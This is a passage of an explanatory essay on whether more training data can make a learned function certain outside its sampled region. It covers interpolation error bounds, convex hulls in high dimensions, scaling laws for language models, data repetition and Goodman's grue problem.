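# Can more training data make a learned function's behaviour certain outside the sampled region?

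## What is being asked, and what would count as certainty?

A machine-learning system receives a function's values at a finite number of inputs and works out a rule for supplying values at other inputs. Suppose somebody hangs weights of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10 kilograms from a spring and measures its length each time. The eleven readings lie on a straight line, starting at 10 centimetres with no weight and rising by 2 centimetres per kilogram. Extending the line gives a length of 40 centimetres under 15 kilograms, which is right for many springs. But a spring that passes its elastic limit at 12 kilograms would give the same eleven readings and be longer than 40 centimetres under 15 kilograms.

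The natural remedy is to take more readings. Increasing the weight one gram at a time would give 10,001 readings instead of eleven. The question is whether any number of such readings could make anyone certain about what happens at 15 kilograms, and whether the answer changes when the learner is a neural network and its inputs are photographs or sentences.

### The target function and the learned function

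The true relation between weight and length is the target function, which the learner ought to recover. Training produces the learned function. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes training as adjusting parameters, which are numbers inside the system, so that an internal function approximates a real-world one. A straight line has two parameters, its slope and its starting height, while current neural networks have millions or billions. Developers usually hold back some examples as test data to check whether the learned function also fits inputs that were not used to adjust the parameters.

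Whether the learned function is right at 15 kilograms is a separate question from whether anyone can know what it will output there, right or wrong. If the function is a straight line, anyone can find its output by putting 15 into the formula. A tester can also run a large network on any single input, but there are too many inputs outside the training data to test them all, so a claim about all of them has to rest on some fact about the shape of the function.

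A learned function's behaviour outside the sampled region can be predictable but wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) reports an experiment in which the target is the sum of three inputs, weighted 2, 3 and 1, plus a little noise. The training inputs all lay between 0 and 1, so the outputs reached at most about 6. The basic decision-tree model in the comparison cannot return a value outside the range of its training outputs. The test inputs lay between 1.3 and 2, where the true values ran from 7.8 to 12. Anyone who knew the target could therefore have predicted roughly what the model would return there, and that it would be wrong every time.

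Other functions besides the straight line fit the eleven spring readings. For example, a learner that copies the value of the nearest example fits all eleven perfectly, and it predicts 30 centimetres for 15 kilograms. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one function over another that fits the data equally well. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, points out that infinitely many functions pass through any finite set of points, and that they differ between the points as well as beyond them. People handle this by preferring a smooth or simple function, or by spreading probability over the candidates.

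### Density and coverage

"More data" can mean greater density or greater coverage. Density is how closely the samples sit within the sampled region, the part of the input space that the training examples come from. Coverage is how much of the input space that region includes. For example, taking readings at every gram up to 10 kilograms, rather than at every kilogram, raises the density a thousandfold but doesn't change the coverage.

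A single number captures density well: the fill distance, the largest distance from any point of the region to its nearest sample. Climaco and Garcke (2023), in *On minimizing the training set fill distance in machine learning regression*, write it as

h = max over x in D of ( min over x_j in L of ‖x − x_j‖ ),

where L is the set of training inputs and D, in their case, a finite pool of inputs from which somebody chooses which ones to label. They prove that the largest expected error over the pool has a ceiling that rises in proportion to h, as long as neither the target nor the error changes too abruptly from one input to the next. The value of h depends on how one measures distance, which is easy for kilograms and much less so for sentences.

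For the spring, readings at every kilogram from 0 to 10 have a fill distance of half a kilogram over that region. Readings at every gram reduce it to half a gram. If the region of interest runs from 0 to 15 kilograms instead, the fill distance is 5 kilograms with either the eleven readings or the ten thousand. Adding one reading at 15 kilograms would reduce it to 2.5.

### What "outside" can mean

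With one input, there is little doubt about whether 15 lies inside the sampled region, but with several inputs, writers use at least three different boundaries for that region, and a point can be inside one and outside another.

The simplest way to define the boundary is by range: an input is outside if some coordinate is larger or smaller than in any training example, as in the tree experiment, where every test coordinate exceeded 1. But an input can be within the range of every coordinate and still be unlike anything in the data. Suppose the experimenter with the spring also records the temperature, and happens to hang light weights only on cold days and heavy ones only on warm days. A heavy weight on a cold day is within both ranges, but no training example combines the two.

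The convex hull catches that case. Ord defines it as the set of all weighted averages of the data points, with weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. In a plane, it is the polygon formed by a rubber band stretched around the points. On this usage, interpolation is prediction inside the hull and extrapolation is prediction outside it. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) traces the practice of trusting a neural network only inside the hull of its training data back to Courrieu in 1994.

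Ord also distinguishes hyperpolation, which is prediction outside the subspace that holds the data. If the experimenter takes every reading at 20 degrees, the data lie on a line within the plane of weights and temperatures, and a prediction for 5 degrees concerns a point off that line. Hyperpolation can occur unexpectedly. Freeborn recounts an experiment in which Gary Marcus trained a small network, using only even numbers, to return whatever number it received. The network handled other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones. On the number line, 7 lies between 6 and 8. But if the numbers enter the network as binary digits, the last digit of every training example is 0, so every odd number lies outside the subspace that holds the data.

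A gap in the data can lie inside both the range and the hull. If the experimenter skips all weights between 4 and 6 kilograms, 5 kilograms is still inside both, but no reading comes from anywhere near it. *Everything all at once* (2025), a paper on exposure to pesticide mixtures, warns that regions inside the hull may have poor or no support in the data. The third boundary, the support of a distribution, is the smallest closed set of inputs that holds all of its probability. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) calls a problem out-of-support when some set of inputs has positive probability in use but zero probability in training.

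Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of training inputs and that of the inputs met in use. In the milder kind, the two distributions have the same support, meaning they cover the same possible inputs, and only the frequencies differ. A hospital that starts to see more elderly patients has this kind of shift if its system was trained on some elderly patients already. In the other kind, some inputs met in use fall outside the training support, as when a hospital opens its first children's ward. Error on new inputs from the training distribution is called in-distribution error, and error on inputs from a different distribution is called out-of-distribution error.

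Writers on language models sometimes use "support" more strictly. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (Cen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the set of word sequences that actually occurred in training, and notes that a deployed model almost never receives one of those sequences again. By that standard, nearly every prompt is outside the support, including prompts that could just as easily have been in the training text. The paper also measures how far a prompt lies from its nearest training sequence, which is more informative than a yes or no. From here on, "the sampled region" means the support of the training distribution, excluding any holes, rather than the list of training examples.

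### The convex hull in high dimensions

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that once data have more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the convex hull of the old ones, for any dataset present computers can handle. A small photograph has thousands of dimensions, one for each colour value of each pixel. Their geometric argument challenges the common view that a learner is safe between its data points and at risk beyond them.

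Suppose each point has 100 independent coordinates, each following a bell curve with standard deviation 1. A typical new point lies about 10 units from the centre, because the squares of its coordinates add up to about 100. The point can be inside the samples' convex hull only if at least one sample extends at least as far in the point's direction. Along any one direction, the samples follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, so that sample would have to be ten standard deviations out. The probability of this is about 10⁻²³ per sample, so the hull of even a billion samples would almost never contain the new point.

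For points spread evenly through a ball, Balestriero and colleagues cite a threshold of 2^(d/2)/d samples in d dimensions, which is about 11 trillion when d is 100. Their figure looks too low. *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (2018) and *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (2020) both state that the number of points needed to fill a ball grows faster than exponentially with the dimension. The 2020 paper adds that exponentially many points are enough for a cube. The correction makes interpolation in a ball even rarer than Balestriero and colleagues claimed. The basic observation was also not new in 2021. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that high-dimensional volume concentrates near the boundary, so data of high intrinsic dimension require extrapolation even when their distribution has not changed.

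Real images often vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, and Balestriero and colleagues tested in two ways whether this makes interpolation more likely. They first used data on a one-dimensional curve that winds through many dimensions. The curve's low dimension did not help, because interpolation depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the whole curve. They then used the internal representation that a trained image network computes, which has 512 coordinates. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, 92 per cent of test images fell inside the hull of the training images when the comparison used 10 of those coordinates, 21 per cent when it used 20, and none when it used 30.

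Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepted the geometry but disputed the conclusion. He trained a second network to compress the last hidden layer of simple image classifiers, and found that four to eight numbers were enough to preserve their accuracy. In that compressed space, nearly all test images lay inside the hull. With sixteen numbers only about half did, so he could compare the images inside the hull with those outside it. Distance to the nearest training image predicted mistakes much better than hull membership did. Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the hull of the others, and showed that popular methods for reducing data to two dimensions do not preserve this property. Whether a point counts as inside the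 hull thus depends on the choice of coordinates. Freeborn thinks both accounts are probably right, in that most predictions lie outside the hull but are close to interpolation along the curved surface where natural data lie.

*Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (Yousefzadeh and Mollick, 2021) reports a result that is even harder to reconcile with the everyday picture. The CIFAR-10 test images were all outside the hull of the training images, at distances between 1 and 27 per cent of its diameter. Replacing each test image with the nearest point on the hull, where interpolation supposedly begins, reduced a trained network's accuracy from above 90 per cent to 33 per cent. The replacements were mostly vague blurs that people would also struggle to name, and the hull contains many such averages that no camera would produce.

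So the hull is a poor place to draw the line between what a learner has evidence about and what it has none about. The test images in these studies come from the same distribution as the training images, so success on them is success inside the support, even when they fall outside the hull. It doesn't show that networks are reliable outside the support.

### Four grades of certainty

"Certain" can describe claims of very different strength, as the spring can illustrate. Suppose we know that the target is a straight line up to 15 kilograms.

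If the readings are exact, two of them determine the line, so the length under 15 kilograms is 40 centimetres. This is a logical proof because no other value is compatible with the premises.

If each reading may be wrong by up to 0.1 centimetres, the readings cannot determine the exact value at 15 kilograms, but they do give a guaranteed error bound, which is a limit the error cannot exceed. A line through the readings at 0 and 10 kilograms is wrong by at most 0.2 centimetres at 15, because the error there is one and a half times the error at 10, minus half the error at 0.

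If the reading errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 centimetres, the line's error has no upper limit, because a bell curve allows reading errors of any size. The line is still within about 0.31 centimetres of the truth with 95 per cent probability. Learning theory mostly proves bounds of this sort, which hold with high probability. The sample complexity of a problem is the number of examples that suffices for a stated error with a stated probability.

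The weakest grade of certainty is convergence in the limit of infinite data. If we know only that the reading errors are independent, average out to zero and have a finite spread of unknown size, the best-fitting line still approaches the true one as we take more readings across the region from 0 to 10, and its value at 15 approaches the true value there. But we can't work out from this alone how large the remaining error is after any finite number of readings.

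The same grades apply to claims about what a system will do. We can prove that the tree model's predictions never leave the range of its training outputs, but the proof doesn't make those predictions any less wrong.

In the spring example, every grade relied on the assumption that the line continues to 15 kilograms. Hay and Sharon (2026), in *Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees*, make this kind of assumption explicit. They call extrapolation "fundamentally under-determined" by noisy samples from the sampled region, so they add auxiliary functions called anchors, which can come from a physical model, for instance. Each anchor has a certified maximum distance δ from the target over the region outside. Any candidate function that also stays within δ of the anchor there is guaranteed to be within 2δ of the target, with no probability involved. Such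 worst-case bounds are often too loose to be useful, so Hay and Sharon also offer a bound that holds with a probability the user chooses. This bound is typically much tighter, but it also assumes that the fitted function's error has no preferred direction among the functions the method can represent.

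## What does denser sampling settle inside the region, and how fast do the gains shrink?

Predictions inside the sampled region also need an assumption. Suppose the spring readings at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10 kilograms are exact, and add to the straight line a wave of 5 sin(πx) centimetres, where x is the weight in kilograms. The wave is zero at every whole number, so the new function fits all eleven readings, yet at 4.5 kilograms it lies 5 centimetres above the line. Readings at every gram would rule out this wave, but not 5 sin(1000πx), which is zero at every gram and reaches 5 centimetres halfway between two of them. The same construction is possible for any finite number of readings, with a wave of any height.

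No real spring behaves like that, because its length would have to change by 10 centimetres when the load changed by a single gram. Ruling out that behaviour assumes a limit on how quickly the target can change. Once someone puts a number on that limit, denser sampling starts to give guarantees.

### Error bounds between neighbouring samples

Suppose the spring's length never changes by more than L centimetres per kilogram. The simplest learner copies the value of the nearest reading. If x is a new weight and x_j is the nearest sampled one, the target's values at the two weights differ by at most L times the distance between them, and that distance is at most the fill distance h. So

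|f(x) − f(x_j)| ≤ L‖x − x_j‖ ≤ Lh.

With L equal to 3 and a reading at every kilogram, h is half a kilogram and the error is at most 1.5 centimetres. With a reading at every gram, the error is at most 0.0015 centimetres. The error limit shrinks in proportion to the fill distance, and the argument works for any number of inputs. It also covers other learners that fit the samples exactly, but if the learned function's slope can reach K, the limit becomes (L + K)h, so the guarantee depends on the learned function as well as the target.

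Joining neighbouring readings with straight lines does better when the slope itself changes gradually. Suppose the target's second derivative, the rate at which its slope changes, never exceeds M in size. Take a gap of width w between readings at a and b, and let e(x) be the target minus the joining line. This error is zero at a and at b. Now pick a point x inside the gap and subtract from the error the parabola that is zero at a and b and equals e(x) at x. The remainder is zero at three points, so its slope is zero at two points between them, and its second derivative is zero at some point c between those two. A straight line has no second derivative and a parabola has a constant one, which gives

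e(x) = ½ f″(c)(x − a)(x − b).

The absolute value of (x − a)(x − b) is largest at the midpoint, where it is w²/4, so the error is at most w²M/8.

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) calculates the error for the target x², whose second derivative is 2 everywhere. The error at the midpoint of every gap is exactly w²/4, which equals the general bound, so that bound can't be improved.

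If the spring's slope changes by at most 0.2 centimetres per kilogram for each added kilogram, straight lines between readings one kilogram apart are wrong by at most 0.025 centimetres. Taking readings one gram apart, a thousand times as densely, reduces this limit on the error a millionfold, to a quarter of a nanometre, which is roughly the width of an atom.

The limit just calculated does not hold where the slope changes suddenly. If the spring passes its elastic limit at 4.5 kilograms and its slope jumps from 2 to 3 centimetres per kilogram, the line between the readings at 4 and 5 is wrong by 0.25 centimetres at the bend, ten times that limit. More readings still help, but the error near the bend now shrinks only in proportion to w. If the target itself jumps in value, as when an image classifier's correct answer switches from "cat" to "dog", its slope has no bound. Denser samples then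 locate the jump more closely, so fewer inputs are in doubt and the average error goes to zero. The largest error does not, because some inputs close to the jump can still get an entirely wrong answer.

Errors in the readings also limit how much denser sampling helps. If each reading may be wrong by up to 0.1 centimetres, a line between two of them can be wrong by that much on top of the interpolation error. Going from kilogram to gram spacing then lowers the guaranteed maximum error only from 0.125 centimetres to just over 0.1. More readings can help if their errors tend to cancel out, but they then reduce the probable or average error, not the guaranteed maximum.

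### The cost of more inputs

These bounds shrink quickly for the spring because it has only one input variable. If each variable runs from 0 to 1, a grid of samples spaced 0.1 apart needs 11 points for one variable, 121 for two, and 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, for ten. This growth is known as the curse of dimensionality.

The 26 billion points in ten dimensions leave larger gaps than the eleven points on a line. The centre of a grid cell is farthest from any sample, at half the cell's diagonal, which is 0.05 on the line but 0.16 in ten dimensions. Reducing this fill distance to 0.05 in ten dimensions takes a grid with 33 points along each axis, or about 1.5 million billion points in all. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, so a grid with just two values per coordinate would contain about 10⁹²⁵ pictures.

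Smoothness reduces the number of pieces needed, but that number still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The straight-line error shrinks with w², so an error of ε needs cells about √ε wide along each axis. Rocha and colleagues derive from this that the number of flat pieces needed in d dimensions grows like ε^(−d/2). They note that Yarotsky proved matching upper and lower bounds for neural networks built from flat pieces. Leaving constants aside, an error of 0.01 takes about ten pieces with one input and ten billion with ten inputs.

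Dense sampling takes fewer examples if the inputs lie on a curved surface with only a few dimensions, because the examples then need to be dense only along that surface. Bonnasse-Gahot's compressed images suggest that some photographs lie on such a surface. But this is another assumption, and it doesn't help with inputs off the surface.

### The best possible rate with noisy data

With noisy readings, a learner has to average over neighbours, and it must decide how far away a neighbour can be. Suppose it divides the region into cells of width b and fits a simple curve in each. With n samples in d dimensions, a cell holds about n·b^d of them, so noise contributes a squared error of order 1/(n·b^d), which is large when cells are small. If the target has s bounded derivatives, a suitable polynomial within the cell misses it by about b^s, which contributes a squared error of order b^(2s) and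 is large when cells are large. The best compromise makes the two contributions equal, with b about n^(−1/(2s+d)). The mean squared error is then of order

n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

Charles Stone proved in 1982 that no method can achieve a better rate across all targets with that degree of smoothness. With s equal to 2 and one input, the exponent is 4/5, so halving the error takes about 2.4 times as much data (2^(5/4)). With 20 inputs, the exponent is 1/6, so halving the error takes 64 times as much data, and cutting it to a quarter takes 4,096 times as much.

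Most of that need for data comes from the dimension, not the noise. With exact readings, 20 inputs and the same smoothness, halving the squared error still takes about 32 times the data. Greater smoothness helps far more than removing the noise. If the target had 20 bounded derivatives instead of two, halving the error with noisy data would take 2.8 times as many samples, and if the target were known to be linear, it would take twice as many. However, the learner must get this knowledge about the target from something other than the samples.

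Stone's rate also describes the hardest targets in the class, so a particular target may be much easier to learn. Like most sample-complexity theorems, it applies to the average error over inputs from the sampled region.

### What more data changes in a trained network

Those results concern the best possible method. Rocha and colleagues measured how actual networks behave when trained to approximate x² between −3 and 3. Each network had a single layer of twelve ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs zero up to some threshold and rises in a straight line beyond it. The network's output is a sum of such units, so it consists of straight pieces with at most twelve bends, or breakpoints.

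Networks trained on 5, 10, 25 and 150 evenly spaced points had 10, 10, 11 and 12 breakpoints, respectively, where the slope changed noticeably, while the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052. With 5 points, the network already had nearly all of its usable breakpoints, so most of the improvement came from moving them to better places.

Beyond a certain sampling density, the network's size limits the error, and more samples of the same curve make no difference. Joining the 150 points with straight lines would give an error of at most 0.0004. A network with twelve breakpoints has only thirteen straight pieces to cover a range of length 6, and even the best arrangement of them is wrong by about 0.027 somewhere.

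Trained networks also fall short of what they could represent. In a separate test with eight network widths and three random starts for each, Rocha and colleagues compared each trained network's largest error with the smallest possible for its number of pieces. All 24 networks had larger errors than this optimum, by factors between 1.3 and 14.9. All but one also did worse than joining evenly spaced points on the curve with the same number of pieces. So a bound derived for the ideal interpolant does not automatically apply to a trained network, even inside the sampled region, and someone has to check the network itself.

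Small errors can also grow when one learned function passes its output to another. Rocha and colleagues prove a bound on this growth. If each of five stages is wrong by at most 0.01 and can at most double any error it receives, the bound allows a final error of up to 0.31. This assumes that every stage is accurate on any input it receives, but an earlier error may push a later stage's input outside the region that stage was trained on.

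### Scaling laws for language models

Nobody knows how smooth the function from a page of text to its next word is, so researchers measure how error falls as the amount of data grows. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss, measured in nats, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A loss of 3 nats is equivalent to choosing among e³, or about 20, equally likely tokens, and this number is called the model's perplexity.

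As the number D of training tokens grows, the loss closely follows a power law,

L(D) = E + B/D^β,

where E, B and β are constants that researchers fit to a series of training runs. Hestness and colleagues reported curves of this kind for several tasks in 2017, and Kaplan and colleagues studied them systematically for language models in 2020. Hoffmann and colleagues revised the picture in 2022. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they fitted more than 400 models. Their formula, known as the Chinchilla law after the model they built with it, adds a term for the number N of parameters:

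L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

The constant E is the irreducible loss. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies it with the loss of a predictor that knows the true probabilities. Even that predictor has some loss, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is the reducible loss, which measures how far the learned function is from the target. Part of it comes from the model's limited size and part from limited data.

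In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on FineWeb, a large collection of filtered web text. Their fit to runs that saw each token once has E = 1.84, A = 217, α = 0.300, B = 4,964 and β = 0.427. For a model with 250 million parameters, it gives a loss of 4.39 nats with 100 million tokens, of which 1.89 are due to limited data. The data part falls to 1.05 nats with 400 million tokens, 0.59 with 1.5 billion and 0.33 with 6 billion. These increases, each about fourfold, lower the loss by 0.85, 0.45 and 0.27 nats. Unlimited data would still leave the loss at 2.49 nats because the model's limited size adds 0.66 to E, much as having only twelve breakpoints limited the small network.

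If the model is large enough for its own term not to matter, halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/β) times as much data. An exponent of 1 would mean twice as much, an exponent of 0.5 four times, and an exponent of 0.1 about a thousand times. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted runs by Hoffmann and colleagues and added experiments of their own with small networks. The 2026 fits compare as follows:

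| Training runs | Who fitted them | Data exponent β | Data needed to halve the data part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, all model sizes together | Barkeshli and colleagues | 0.37 | 6.6 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, each model size separately | Barkeshli and colleagues | about 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 to 3 times |
| Two-layer networks on educational web text | Barkeshli and colleagues | 0.51 | 3.9 times |
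| Small models on FineWeb | Lovelace and colleagues | 0.43 | 5.1 times |
| Small models on FineWeb-Edu, a more strictly filtered collection | Lovelace and colleagues | 0.46 | 4.5 times |

All of these curves describe in-distribution error. Lovelace and colleagues, for example, computed the loss on 1,000 held-out documents from the same collection as the training text. Their curve does not give the loss on other kinds of text, however large D becomes. The effect of more data on error when conditions change must be measured separately.

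Even within the distribution, the loss is an average. If one kind of passage supplies one token in a million, and the model's loss is 10 nats higher on each of those tokens, the average rises by only 0.00001 nats, which no learning curve would reveal. A scaling law is therefore weaker than the bound for the spring, which limits the error at every point between the samples.

### How far to trust the fitted constants

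The laws fit their runs very well, but the constants depend on how the researchers trained and counted. Lovelace and colleagues repeated their runs with stronger weight decay, which pulls a network's parameters towards zero during training. The data exponent rose from 0.43 to 0.53, yet the loss in single-pass training was higher at every computing budget. The fitted E also rose by 0.2 nats. Weight decay can't change how unpredictable web text is, so at least one of the two values of E is not a measurement of that unpredictability.

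Constants do not transfer well between laboratories either. Muennighoff and colleagues based their 2023 law on constants from the Hoffmann runs. Although the two sets of runs used the same text collection, Lovelace and colleagues found that those constants explained 71 per cent of the variation among Muennighoff's single-pass runs, compared with 99 per cent for constants refitted to Muennighoff's own runs. Barkeshli and colleagues add that leaving out E, as some earlier work did, can produce an exponent less than half its proper value.

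Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams disagreed about how to use extra computing power. Kaplan's team concluded that most of it should go to larger models, while Hoffmann's concluded that model size and data should grow together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes the disagreement to Kaplan's use of models that had not finished learning. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced most of the disagreement with two-layer networks by changing only whether they counted the parameters that represent individual tokens. Their explanation has the advantage of having been tested directly, though on much smaller models.

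A scaling law is itself a function fitted to a sampled region and then used outside it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats it as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem. Lovelace and colleagues say they cannot confirm their exponents at the size of the largest current models. Scaling-law data can also have the same problem as data that lie on a line within a plane. If every run uses 20 tokens per parameter, model size and data always grow together, and the fit cannot reliably separate their effects. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) compares laws fitted to such runs with laws fitted to a wider spread of ratios, and concludes that this coverage is critical for robust extrapolation.

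### Why the exponent has the value it does

Stone's rate suggests that the exponent might depend on the dimension of the data. Sharma and Kaplan, among others, have shown that power laws follow if the data lie on a smooth surface. Barkeshli and colleagues doubt that this explains language, because sequences of separate tokens do not form an obvious surface.

A more popular explanation starts from the fact that a few words and patterns are very common while most are rare. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) treats the reducible loss as a sum over many separate patterns, where the k-th most common has a frequency proportional to k^(−a), with a greater than 1. The loss can then follow a power law in the amount of data. Suppose a learner masters a pattern after seeing it about once. After D examples it has mastered roughly the D^(1/a) most common patterns, and the total frequency of the rest is of order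 D^(−(a−1)/a). If a is 1.5, the loss falls as D^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times the data. On this account, the error that remains after a lot of training is concentrated in rare patterns.

*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) analyses a linear model that can be solved exactly. When there are fewer samples than input features, the exponent depends on how quickly the features' variances fall off from largest to smallest. With many more samples than features, the exponent becomes 1 whatever the variances are. So an exponent measured over one range of data sizes may not hold over the next.

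Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the data exponent for real text from two measurable quantities: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the model sees more of the preceding text. Their formula has no adjustable constants, and it matched the measured curves for two types of network on two very different text collections.

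Other experiments suggest that the loss can follow a power law even when the data contain none. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer networks to predict the next step of a random walk on a graph of about 8,000 randomly connected points. The data had no power law, but the loss still followed one, with an average data exponent of 0.75. A program that just counted the steps would have reached an exponent of 1. When they moved from simplified imitations of language to real text, the data exponent stayed near 0.5, but the exponent for model size fell considerably.

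*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) hypothesises this sort of stability, in which changes in the data or the network's design alter the coefficients A and B but not the exponents. If so, better text would lower the whole curve without making it steeper. Cagnetta's team would expect a steeper curve wherever the text's statistics differ in the right way. Lovelace and colleagues found exponents of 0.43 and 0.46 for two collections of web text. That difference is too small to decide between these views, especially since weight decay alone moved the exponent by 0.1.

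### Going over the same data again

High-quality text is running short. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate that training sets would match the whole stock of public human-written text in 2026. Developers therefore often train on the same text several times. A repeated sample adds no new point to the region, so the fill distance stays the same, but the loss can still fall because the model does not learn everything in the text from a single pass.

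Muennighoff and colleagues modelled this in 2023 by converting repeated tokens into an equivalent number of fresh ones. For U unique tokens and R additional passes, the equivalent is

U·(1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))),

where R* is a fitted constant. Lovelace and colleagues obtained a value of 7.75 for R* on their own runs. The first repetition is then worth about 94 per cent of the same amount of new text, but even endless repetition is worth no more than 8.75 times the original text.

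In practice the result can be worse, because a model trained on the same text too many times starts to memorise it, and its loss on new text rises. The 2023 formula cannot represent this rise. Lovelace and colleagues instead counted repeated tokens as fresh and added a penalty proportional to R·N/U, which grows with the number of repetitions and with the model's size relative to the text. With this one added constant, their law explained 95 per cent of the variation among repeated runs, against 58 per cent for the 2023 formula. In a more detailed version of the law, the penalty for a model with 250 million parameters is about 0.135 nats after eight passes over 200 million tokens. Increasing weight decay tenfold reduced the penalty constant by about 70 per cent.

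Baron and colleagues showed in October 2026 that models can learn still more from the same text. They trained on 100 million tokens from FineWeb and adjusted the learning rate and weight decay to the model's size and the number of passes. They also averaged the predictions of several networks started from different random parameters. An earlier recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35 nats, with about 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, and further computation raised the loss. The new recipe reached 3.27 nats with the same amount of computation and just under 3.20 with ten times as much, a perplexity 14 per cent lower than the earlier recipe's best.

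Averaging also has diminishing returns. If the networks' errors are independent, the gain from m networks is proportional to 1 − 1/m, so two networks provide half the possible gain and ten provide nine tenths. The 100 million tokens stayed the same throughout, so the whole improvement came from the learner, its settings and the extra compute.

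## Why can data alone not fix the function elsewhere?

Closer readings would have exposed any of the waves in the spring example. Beyond the last reading, there are alternatives that no spacing exposes. Take the function

b(x) = 0 for x ≤ 10, and b(x) = e^(−1/(x − 10)) for x > 10,

and suppose that a second spring has a length of 10 + 2x + 20b(x) centimetres under x kilograms. Up to 10 kilograms, it is exactly as long as the first spring, whose length is 10 + 2x. At 10.1 kilograms it is longer by about a hundredth of a millimetre. At 15 kilograms its length is 56.4 centimetres instead of 40.

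### A bump outside the sampled region

The two springs have the same length at every load between 0 and 10 kilograms, so even a reading at every point in that range could not distinguish them. The function b is also smooth, and its value and all its derivatives are zero at 10 kilograms, so a perfect measurement of how the length is changing there would not help either. Choosing a different number in place of the 20, positive or negative, can give any length at 15 kilograms. A stronger assumption than smoothness, such as that the target is analytic (equal to its Taylor series near every point), would exclude b, but that assumption does not come from the readings.

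The construction works with any number of inputs. Let x₀ be a point outside the sampled region. The region is a closed set, so x₀ lies at some distance r greater than zero from it. The function

b(x) = exp(1 − r²/(r² − ‖x − x₀‖²)) within distance r of x₀, and 0 everywhere else,

equals 1 at x₀ and falls smoothly to 0 by the time it reaches the region. Adding any multiple of it to the target changes the value at x₀ by that amount and changes nothing at any input that could occur in training. The point x₀ can also lie in a hole, with samples on every side.

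Any learner given the readings from either spring returns the same prediction for 15 kilograms, because the readings are identical. The true lengths are 16.4 centimetres apart, so the prediction is wrong by at least 8.2 centimetres for one of the springs. Random errors in the readings don't change this, provided they have the same distribution for both springs. No prediction is within 8 centimetres of both lengths, so a learner that comes that close with 95 per cent probability for the straight spring does so with at most 5 per cent probability for the other. This holds for any number of readings, so the learner cannot converge to the truth for both springs. Without a further assumption, none of the four grades of certainty about the target can be achieved.

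Changing a learned function only outside the sampled region leaves its training error the same, because that error depends only on the function's outputs at the training inputs. Its error on test data from the sampled region also stays the same. The data alone therefore do not determine which of the equally well-fitting functions the trained system will compute. That also depends on the learner, including its form, settings and starting parameters.

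### Hume and Goodman

David Hume raised the general problem in the eighteenth century. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) presents his argument as a fork. Deduction cannot show that the future will resemble the past, because a future that doesn't would involve no contradiction. Experience cannot show it either, because any inference from past experience to the future already assumes that resemblance. The two springs illustrate the deductive half, since each is consistent with everything observed.

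In 1954 the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that assuming the future will resemble the past does not determine a single prediction. He called a thing "grue" if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or if it is not examined before that date and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. Extending the pattern "green" leads to the prediction that emeralds first examined after the date will be green, while extending "grue" leads to the prediction that they will be blue. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain that even if we were guaranteed to be right to extend past patterns, we still would not know which pattern to extend.

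Goodman argued that whether a definition has to mention a date depends on the vocabulary one starts with. He was replying to the objection that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions one. "Bleen" is defined like "grue" but with the colours exchanged, and someone who grew up with these two words would have to mention the date to define "green".

The same move works with the springs. Suppose a laboratory records z = y − 20b(x) instead of the length y. The second spring then follows the straight line z = 10 + 2x, while the ordinary spring bends downwards after 10 kilograms. Up to 10 kilograms y and z are equal, so readings in that range give no reason to record one rather than the other. There may be good reasons to prefer y, but they have to come from something other than those readings.

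### Counting the functions that fit

Two functions that fit the data but differ elsewhere are enough to rule out certainty, and Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show by counting, in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, that such functions are not rare. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and the learner has the correct outputs for m of the inputs. Each of the other n − m inputs can have any of the k outputs, so k^(n−m) functions fit the data. Fixing the output at one unseen input leaves k^(n−m−1) of them, whichever output one chooses. The functions that fit the data are therefore split equally among the possible outputs at every unseen input.

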